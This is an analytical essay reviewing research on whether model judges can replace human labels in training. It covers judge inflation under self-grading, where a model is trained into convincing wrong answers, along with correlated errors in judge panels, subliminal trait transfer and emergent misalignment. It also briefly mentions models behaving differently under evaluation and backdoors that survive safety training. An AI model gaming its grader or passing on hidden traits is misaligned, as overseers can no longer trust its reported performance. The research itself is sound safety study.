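Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens when a model learns from its own grading. The main experiment used a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded each one without a reference answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question, then trained the model to prefer the accepted ones through direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. Zhou ran this loop twice and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

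Meanwhile, a program compared the final answers with the dataset's answer key, which neither the model nor the judge received. The results were used only to measure how much the judge overstated the model's performance, not to train the model.

On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a longer version with five rounds, the judge's acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

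Zhou also had the original, unchanged judge grade wrong answers from before and after training on a sample of 128 questions. The share it accepted rose from 65% to 89%, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. The accepted wrong answers from after training were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

The inflation appeared only when the judge's verdicts supplied the reward, so DPO did not cause it either. In a control run, Zhou kept the algorithm and the data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

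### How a wrong answer can pay as well as a right one

The size of the gap follows from three numbers. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts (its true-positive rate) and $f$ its false-positive rate. The pass rate is then

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

and subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t)$$

The gap is the wrong answers that the judge accepts minus the right answers that it rejects, each as a share of all answers. Before training, Zhou's model had an accuracy of 0.209, and the judge had a true-positive rate of 0.964 and a false-positive rate of 0.651. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would accept about 201 of the 209 right ones and about 515 of the 791 wrong ones, so fewer than three in ten accepted answers would be right. The pass rate is therefore 0.716, and the gap is 0.507.

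These figures also show why training went wrong. If the model learns to solve a problem it used to get wrong, the chance of acceptance rises from 0.651 to 0.964, a gain of 0.313. If it instead makes the wrong answer fully convincing, the chance rises to 1, a gain of 0.349. The judge therefore rewards a fully convincing wrong answer slightly more than a correct solution. In one of the three runs, the false-positive rate after training was 0.906 and the true-positive rate was 0.965, so the chance of acceptance was only 0.059 higher for a correct solution than for a typical wrong one.

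Zhou derives a limit from the same equation. Since the pass rate $f$ can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong. This limit is true by definition, so the informative result is how close training came to it. With an initial accuracy of 0.209, the largest possible gap was 0.791, and the model reached a gap of 0.735.

The limit also explains why the effect is small when a model is usually right. Zhou had the model return only a short structured answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. When the model could reason first, its accuracy was 0.836 on a variant of the test and the gap after training was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was 0.893 and the judge slightly understated it. Larger models now solve nearly all of GSM8K, so any gap there would be very small.

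Other features of the experiment limit what it shows about current systems. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and the judge had to give its scores and an explanation within 256 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. The effect also varied from run to run. With Gemma-3-12B as both the model being trained and the judge, three of five runs showed inflation.

The judge's verdicts can also diverge from test results when the model's reasoning is not suppressed. Zhou, without any training, had a small model write up to 16 programs per problem with its reasoning on, then picked one that the judge accepted. As the number of attempts rose from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's verdicts and the results of hidden tests grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests hardly changed (27% to 29%).

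The risk is therefore greatest when a model works near the limit of its ability. Developers most need a model judge in fields where they have no answer key for a hidden check, so a rising pass rate would look like progress even if the model had not improved.

### When checking is easier than solving

People often expect more of a model judge because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) bases its training method on this difference. One of its tasks is Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, finding 7 × 3 − 2 takes some searching, but checking it takes only two operations.

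Simonds and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve a puzzle, using the model's own grades as the reward. With the most explicit of four grading prompts, it improved by about 20%, as much as when a program did the grading. With the other three, it learned to get wrong solutions accepted. The researchers could tell the good prompt from the bad ones because a program was also checking the solutions. Without it, a developer would have had only the model's own rewards to go by.

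They also found that a model can usefully judge another model that is better at solving the problems. GPT-4o scored 42% on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, but as the judge it helped train a model that improved from 50% to 67%. Integrals suit this arrangement because a judge can check an answer by differentiating it.

The advantage disappears on other tasks. To check whether the primes below 20 add up to 75, a judge has to add them again, which is the original problem. Skimming the working is easier, but that only tests whether it looks plausible, and Zhou's model learned to produce plausible mistakes. The antidepressant question has no quick check either, because the judge would have to wait to see how the patient does.

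### Why a panel of models adds so little

Adding judges from other developers might help, since a wrong answer that fools one judge may not fool the rest. Zhou tried this by having other models grade the trained model's answers. The figures below come from the run with the mildest effect.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Right answers accepted after training |
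|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% | 64% |

As answers became more convincing to Qwen, they also became more convincing to Llama and Gemma, which had no part in the training. After training, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers across all three runs. Using the panel as the reward was even worse, raising the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73% with no change in accuracy.

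Only part of this failure comes from the judges erring on the same answers. At the error rates in the table, three independent judges would have unanimously accepted about 497 of the wrong answers, while the actual panel accepted 581. Most of the failure came from each judge accepting so many wrong answers, and from training raising all three error rates together.

Panels also add little when no model is training against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

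$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges reached about 94%. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree on, so some of the models' shared "errors" may match the readings of a sizeable minority of people.

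Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, polled five open models 25 times each on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They tried five ways of combining the 125 votes, and none consistently beat a single answer. To find out why models agree, they also showed the models strings of 32 random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this agreement, which the researchers attribute to similarities in how the models are built and what they tend to learn.

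### Diversity, accuracy and evidence

Combining models from different families does make their errors less alike, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. If two judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

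$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. Under one method, which reads a model's verdict from its internal activations, the average correlation between models in the same family was 0.36, and at that correlation both judges would accept 9.8%. Across families the correlation was 0.26, which gives 8.2%. Halving each judge's error rate to 10% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would give 4.2%, a much larger improvement than choosing judges from different families.

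The measured difference was smaller than in this example. Under that method, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, while mixed pairs accepted 8.9%. Under a second method, mixed pairs did slightly worse, accepting 8.9% against 8.4%. A developer choosing a second judge should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

Some mistakes that models share can be detected without human labels, by checking whether the models contradict themselves. If two models both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", each is wrong about one of the statements. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the check doesn't detect the mistake. Gorbett and colleagues note that this check finds the least in the models developers most want to use, because those models rarely contradict themselves.

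Evidence from outside the models helps more. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small judges short factual claims, some containing a false number or name. The judges tended to miss the same errors, with correlations of 0.402 for numbers and 0.368 for names. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the false numbers that a stronger model could detect, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. When the judges received a trusted reference text with each claim, that rate fell to zero.

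That test was easy because the references directly contradicted the false claims. The three judges unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false scientific claims without references and none with the published abstracts. Larger models from the same three families unanimously accepted 21 without references, so using larger judges did not make up for the missing evidence in this test.

Medical questions show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined questions on which eight sampled answers all agreed. These unanimous answers were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three medical benchmarks and 79% of the time on a fourth, much harder one. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers tested. Retrieved counter-evidence overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong ones, depending on the benchmark, and 3% to 6% of the right ones.

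These results support the claim that models share mistakes, but they don't show that a person has to judge each answer. For factual claims, a model with the right document may be enough. People wrote and reviewed those documents, so this still relies indirectly on human judgment.

### When agreement between models is good evidence

Liu (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about panels in *LLMs as a Jury*. Four large models from different developers each solved a problem once, without seeing the candidate answers or one another's work. Their most common answer determined which of 12 candidates from one model to select. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, a majority vote among the candidates was right 36.7% of the time. The panel was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible with those candidates. A model that graded the candidates one at a time was right 30.0%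 of the time.

The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.47, higher than in Kohli's panel, so they were not especially independent. The vote still worked because this correlation measures only whether two models fail on the same problem, not whether they give the same wrong answer. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so models that fail can easily give different wrong answers. But a judge that can only accept or reject an answer has just one way to be wrong about it, so two such judges that err on the same answer always agree.

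The value of a unanimous verdict therefore varied a good deal between Liu's tests:

| Test | Problems on which all four models agreed | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 33% | 100% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 85% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 53% | 92.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 13% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 48% | 70.2% |

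Liu inspected the six GPQA problems on which all four models agreed on an answer marked wrong. In two, the answer was right and the grader had misread its format. The other four answers came from habits the models shared. In one chemistry problem, for example, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram.

Multiple-choice questions leave even less room for different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 such questions. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though some of that agreement would happen by chance with only three wrong options. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not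 identify which one.

Models can also make the same mistakes in mathematics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several of their models failed on the same MATH benchmark problem, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

Liu also used agreement as a training signal. A small Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 grade-school problems, and Liu fine-tuned it on the solutions that matched the most common answer of three other models. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 points when it was trained on solutions that matched the true answers and 1.5 when it was trained on solutions that matched its own most common answers. For a model with seven billion parameters, the gains were 8.5 points with other models' answers, 10.5 with the true answers and 9.0 with its own. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little.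 Training on other models' answers still gave most of the benefit of training on true answers in mathematics, where models' wrong answers are most likely to differ.

### Judges that answer first

Zhou's remedy is the most serious challenge to the argument for human anchoring. When Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and accepted the candidate answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge was the same small model and could still see the candidate. The rate was about the same when the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate, and it still accepted 97% of the right answers.

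A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself. If $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the candidate got wrong, then

$$f \le 1 - s$$

Zhou puts the judge's accuracy at 0.93, so the limit is 0.07. The judge that was only instructed to solve the problem exceeded that limit tenfold, so the candidate must have influenced its answer.

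A judge that solved each problem blind also worked as a reward. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. Making the judge blind solved the problem here without any human labels, so the failure of an ordinary model judge is not enough to show that people are necessary.

However, the judge was a far better solver than the model it graded. It got 93% of the problems right with reasoning on, while the model in training got about 21% with reasoning suppressed. A developer training its strongest model has no judge with such an advantage. In the repeat of the experiment with Gemma, the blind judge could write up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge 256, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra working.

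In Zhou's programming experiment, requiring a judge with eight billion parameters to commit to its own solution before giving a verdict reduced the gap between its verdicts and the test results from 0.38 to 0.23. The same requirement increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

A blind judge can also fail if it makes the same errors as the model. Its ability to catch the model's errors is limited by its accuracy on the problems the model got wrong, which may be much lower than its overall accuracy.

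The model trained on blind verdicts didn't become noticeably more accurate, possibly because the training was brief. Even training on the true answers raised accuracy by only 0.03. Zhou showed that a blind judge can resist inflation, but not yet that a model learns much from its verdicts.

### Questions with no single answer

Answering first, like majority voting, works only if there is a way to check whether two answers match. Liu extended the idea to code by running programs from four models on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. When all four programs behaved identically, the chosen program passed hidden tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when they differed.

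A reply to a patient can't be checked by comparing outputs. A judge that commits to tapering an antidepressant would have to reject a reply that recommends continuing it, and vice versa, although clinicians could defend either choice.

Even when a correct answer exists, the judge has to be able to produce it. The Colombian law benchmark also included 737 written-answer questions, for which Manrique and colleagues had two models score each response from 0 to 1 for correctness against an expert's reference answer. No tested model averaged more than 0.451, even those that did well on the multiple-choice questions. A judge that first wrote its own answer in this field would often compare candidates with an incomplete or wrong one.

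Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric instead of an answer, but leaves this to future work. In a similar proposal by Dietz, human experts decide in advance what information a good answer should contain, and a model only looks for that information in each response. For the antidepressant question, a psychiatrist might specify, before reading any replies, that a good answer warns against stopping abruptly and mentions relapse. That judgment is human and made blind to the replies, and the same list can be used for every reply to the question during training.

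Models seem able to do the matching reasonably well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model's rubric scores with those of two of the paper's authors at 24 randomly chosen points in training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores differed by 0.095 on average. The sample was small, and because the authors and the model applied the same rubrics, the comparison can't show whether the rubrics covered the right things. If the psychiatrist forgets to list interactions with the patient's other drugs, a reply that omits them can still get full marks, even if the model applies the list accurately.

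## Whether models pass on their faults through training data

A judge that accepts wrong answers teaches a model to repeat them. Phan also makes a second argument for human anchoring, which would apply even if a model judge never gave a wrong verdict. It concerns where training data comes from:

1. A model may have faults that its developers' tests miss.
2. Training another model on its outputs can pass those faults on.
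3. Filtering the outputs can't be relied on to stop this.
4. Human judgments don't carry a model's faults.
5. Therefore, where no program can check an answer, people should decide whether it is right.

Phan cites two papers from 2024 to support the first premise. Greenblatt and colleagues documented models that behaved differently when they recognized an evaluation. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger, and later safety training did not remove the behavior. These papers show that tests can miss a fault, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

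### Owls in the numbers

The main evidence that faults can pass through filtered data is subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and then have it continue short lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any continuation that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the owl. It also brings owls into answers to everyday questions.

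No answer in this training data is wrong, since any number can continue a random list. Fine-tuning on numbers doesn't cause the preference by itself. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained comparison students on lists from a teacher given a neutral instruction, and these students barely shifted toward the preference.

A student model can pick up harmful traits as well as harmless ones like a fondness for owls. Phan reports that Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, meaning one with harmful tendencies. They removed numbers with negative associations from its lists, but the student still became misaligned. The same happened with filtered code and filtered mathematical reasoning.

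### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains this version. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Training the teacher to classify digits also changes its extra outputs, even though they aren't trained directly, because they depend on the same inner layers. A student with the same starting weights then learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It never sees a digit or a label, yet it classifies digits much better than chance.

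A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. Suppose both networks start from the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On some unrelated input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

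$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, and learning the digits raised the teacher's first weight by 0.3 and its second by 0.1. On a noise image, the extra output equals the first weight plus twice the second, so the teacher's output is 0.5 higher than the student's. A step of size 0.1 raises the student's weights by 0.05 and 0.10, so both move in the same direction as the teacher's did when it learned the digits.

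If the student had started from different weights than the teacher, most of the gap between their outputs would come from differences unrelated to digits, and training the student to close that gap would not necessarily teach it what the teacher had learned.

The theorem covers one small step near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far away. Phan's summary, that the student moves toward the teacher "regardless of the data", is therefore too strong for a full training run. The overlap can also be zero, and a student that moves closer to the teacher doesn't necessarily acquire any particular trait.

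### How robust the effect is

Researchers later reproduced subliminal learning in several open models but disagreed about when it occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute than training all the weights. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, whose rank limits how many directions it can change the model in. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the wording around the question. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) as training did. Without that prompt, it named the wolf 12.9% of the time, not far above the original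 model's 8.9%.

In November, Feng and colleagues corrected part of this account by tuning the learning rate separately for each rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Full training could also pass on the trait, but it needed orders of magnitude more lists, so the effect is not limited to LoRA. Penalties that keep a model close to its starting weights also strengthened transfer, which suggests that the usual ways of limiting how much fine-tuning changes a model may make the effect worse.

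Sharing starting weights with the teacher strongly helped students pick up its preference for an animal, but was not required. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted how many students became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in a control group.

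| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

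Transfer between unrelated models was usually tiny, but in one run with different weights and a different data order, the probability rose by 61 points.

Some traits do not transfer even between copies of one model. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal works much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the transfer disappeared. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector directly to a model did not change its preferences, and none of the four transferred through numbers. This account may apply better to a general attitude than to a gap in knowledge, such as ignorance of a new drug interaction, but the experiment covered only animal preferences.

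Ordinary text gives a model more ways to pass on a trait. In phantom transfer, a variant by Draganov and colleagues, a teacher with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests. Filters remove every answer that mentions the country, and a model judge told the target looks for subtle hints. Students still acquire the preference, including students built on other models. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that the answers do contain faint traces of the preference, which people and model judges can often identify by reading the data. Filtering therefore failed in these tests even though the signal was sometimes detectable.

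### Correct answers in a model's own words

These results challenge Phan's own rule that a model may write answers as long as it doesn't decide which are correct, because in subliminal learning the text itself passes the teacher's traits to the student. Even if a mathematician confirms that every solution a teacher model wrote is correct, a student model that imitates those solutions may pick up the teacher's tendencies along with the mathematics.

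The risk of passing on faults depends on the type of training. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and a problem written by another model serves only as a prompt, so the model doesn't learn to reproduce it. Imitation carries more risk because the model learns to reproduce example answers. Phan prefers this method for questions that divide experts, and one way he suggests to produce the answers is to have an annotator review a language model's draft. On the antidepressant question, a psychiatrist could correct every clinical statement in such a draft but leave most of the model's wording. Having the psychiatrist write the answer would avoid this but cost more.

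### Whether a score can carry a trait

Phan applies the subliminal learning result directly to AI feedback, treating the model judge as a teacher. But the judge writes none of the text that the student learns from, and a verdict can carry far less hidden signal than text can.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences alone are enough to pass on a trait. A student model wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. Using a second copy of the model as the judge, the researchers measured how much an instruction to love cats raised the probability the judge assigned to each continuation. They labeled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. They trained one student on these pairs with DPO, and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

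If the labels carried the judge's preference, the first student should lean toward cats more than the second, and it did on 82% of the test questions. The figure was 96% when the judge preferred lions, but only 52%, about chance, when it preferred pandas. Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as a single bit, but choosing a best and a worst from five continuations has 20 possible outcomes, so a pair can convey up to 4.3 bits. That is still far less information than a list of numbers can convey.

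The procedure was unusually favorable to transfer, because it compared the judge with and without the instruction and so isolated the effect of loving cats. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a more ordinary judge, which chose between two continuations. When the bias came only from the instruction, the result was the reverse of what they expected. The student with the normal labels leaned further toward the target animal on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. When the judge had a trained-in bias as well as the instruction, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%.

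In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) kept the judge's full score and used GRPO, the algorithm from the prime-number example. Two students with one to two billion parameters wrote lists of made-up words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student with a favorite animal, and the reward was the probability it assigned to each list. Kim and Choi compared each student with a twin whose judge had a different favorite. In 17 of 48 settings, they found a statistically reliable shift toward the judge's animal. The shift disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed.

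The shifts were small. They typically changed the relative odds of naming the two animals by about 7% and rarely changed which animal the student named. They also depended on the judge being a copy of the student. With judges from another model family, none of the 46 usable settings met the same standard. Neither did any of 16 tests with larger judges, some of which came from the student's own family. Kim and Choi caution that failing to detect an effect doesn't prove its absence.

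They repeated the experiment with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. At the end of training, six of the 12 settings showed a reliable shift, four toward the judge's disposition and two away from it. The students' implied choices between descriptions of themselves never moved more than one percentage point toward the judge's disposition. All these tests used the probability of a meaningless list as the reward, so they don't show what happens when a judge grades real answers for quality.

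Faults transfer much more strongly when the teacher scores every token, as in on-policy distillation, the method several developers now use to merge specialist models. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students write responses to harmless prompts, while misaligned teachers supplied only the probability of each token. The students became misaligned, more so than students that imitated text written by the teacher. Teacher and student started from the same weights, as they would if a developer built all its specialists from one base model.

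The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Phan's for a judge that gives one verdict per answer. A developer can reduce the risk of hidden transfer by choosing a judge built on a different base model, which is far cheaper than hiring experts.

Human labels don't remove the risk either if a model decides which of them to use. In logit-linear selection, a teacher with a hidden instruction scores the pairs in an existing preference dataset by how much the instruction favors the chosen answer, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring pairs. Feng and colleagues found that this can transfer the teacher's bias, even with pairs from SHP, a dataset in which people wrote the answers and Reddit users' votes determined the preferences, so the bias came from the selection alone. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect, unlike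 the one with numbers, also reaches students built on different models. Developers who use a model to decide which human labels to keep should therefore compare the result with training on a random sample.

### Bad advice and broad misalignment

Training on wrong answers can also make a model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended this to everyday advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned the model on one type of answer at a time.

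Training on correct answers did no harm, but training on either subtly or obviously wrong answers caused broad misalignment. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, which were often absurd, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtle errors also included more technical detail and were harder to notice, so screening may miss them. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar result in a much smaller open model, OLMo 3 7B. More than 95% of the original model's responses were aligned, but after training on wrong advice, over 40% were misaligned.

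Models can become misaligned without imitating bad examples. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model received only a score for each answer, yet it became misaligned in many of the domains they tested. They traced the effect in GPT-4o to an internal feature that represents a "toxic persona". Training on bad advice strengthens this feature, which also influences answers on other subjects. In one case, training on 200 harmless examples was enough to fully suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

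Phan uses Wang and colleagues' results to argue for human anchoring, but those results also apply to human labels. If a grader gave full marks to advice to stop an antidepressant overnight, reinforcement learning would make the same update whether the grader was a model or a tired clinician. Being able to trace the label to an expert makes the error easier to find afterwards, but doesn't make it less harmful in training.

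There are two reasons to expect ordinary human mistakes to do less damage. First, in the main experiments every answer was wrong or the grader consistently rewarded wrong ones, whereas careful annotators make scattered mistakes among mostly correct labels. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the outcome depended on the share of incorrect ones. Second, fine-tuning on human-written data had a weaker effect, causing broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

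Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar difference. Fine-tuning models on web documents about villains, domination and harmful acts did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on synthetic instruction-response pairs based on the same documents did. The synthetic version changed the format as well as the author, so the misalignment could have come from learning to give users harmful answers. Human labels in post-training also apply to answers given to users, so the weak effect of web documents offers only limited reassurance about those labels.

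Phan goes further and suggests that a majority label on a contested psychiatric question could have the same effect, because it marks the minority's approach as wrong. This is speculative, because Wang and colleagues trained on deliberately incorrect answers from GPT-4o, whereas advice to taper an antidepressant and advice to continue it can both be sound.

### Repeated training on generated data

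Model collapse is a different kind of inherited fault. When models train on text from earlier models over several generations, rare content can disappear and errors can accumulate, even if no model started with a harmful trait. Phan cites this research as evidence that training needs human experts, but most of it is about the mixture of real and generated data.

According to Phan, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that models collapsed when each generation trained only on the previous generation's output, but not when the real data stayed in the training set and generated data accumulated alongside it.

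A small example shows why. Suppose that heights in a population have a variance of 100, and a program estimates their mean and variance from ten real measurements. It then generates ten new heights from those estimates, fits a new mean and variance to them, and so on. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ values is on average $(n-1)/n$ times the variance of the distribution they came from, so the average variance after $t$ fits is

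$$V_t = 100\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

Now suppose the program keeps the ten real heights and every generated height, and fits each new estimate to the whole collection. Each new batch of ten is then a smaller share of the total, and the average becomes

$$V_t = 100\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\right)$$

With ten heights in each batch, the results are:

| Number of fits | Average variance, replacing old data | Average variance, keeping all data |
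|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 85.2 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 84.8 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 84.5 |

After 50 rounds of replacement, the program generates people who are nearly all the same height. If it keeps all the earlier data instead, the average variance never falls below 84. Larger batches also slow the decline. With 1,000 heights per batch, the variance would still be about 95 after 50 rounds of replacement. The example is far simpler than a language model, but both have the same basic problem. A finite sample tends to underrepresent the extremes, and the next generation can't recover what is missing.

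Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) went further, claiming that collapse can occur even if only one in a thousand training items is synthetic, and that larger models can make it worse. This claim is disputed, partly because "collapse" has more than one meaning. Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that adding more data no longer improves a model, which can happen with a very small synthetic share. If one height in every thousand comes from a faulty program and is on average 5 cm too high, the estimated mean will be 0.005 cm too high however large the sample. Few people would notice that error, and although the estimate has stopped improving, it hasn't deteriorated from one generation to the next, which is the kind of decline shown in the table.

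An outside check can help even when it is imperfect. Phan describes work by Yunzhen Feng and colleagues (2024), who showed mathematically and in experiments that using a verifier to select generated data can prevent collapse, provided the verifier's verdicts carry some information. Their experiments involved calculating matrix eigenvalues and summarizing news.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 630 right and 120 wrong answers, so 84% of the accepted answers are right, up from 70%. If it accepted both kinds at the same rate, the share would stay at 70%. This calculation covers a single round, before the model has had time to learn which wrong answers the verifier accepts.

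Only some of these results require human input. Kazdan and colleagues' remedy is to retain real data, which for a language model means mostly text that people wrote. This is a reason to preserve human writing, but it doesn't show that experts need to grade a model's answers. The verifier in Yunzhen Feng and colleagues' work only has to be informative, and it can be a program. Yi and colleagues (2025) likewise found that information from an outside verifier prevents decline, and according to Phan, the verifier can be either a person or a stronger model. A developer training its most capable model may have no stronger model to use, so in fields where programs can't check the answers, people are the more likely source of new information.

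## What a human label stands for

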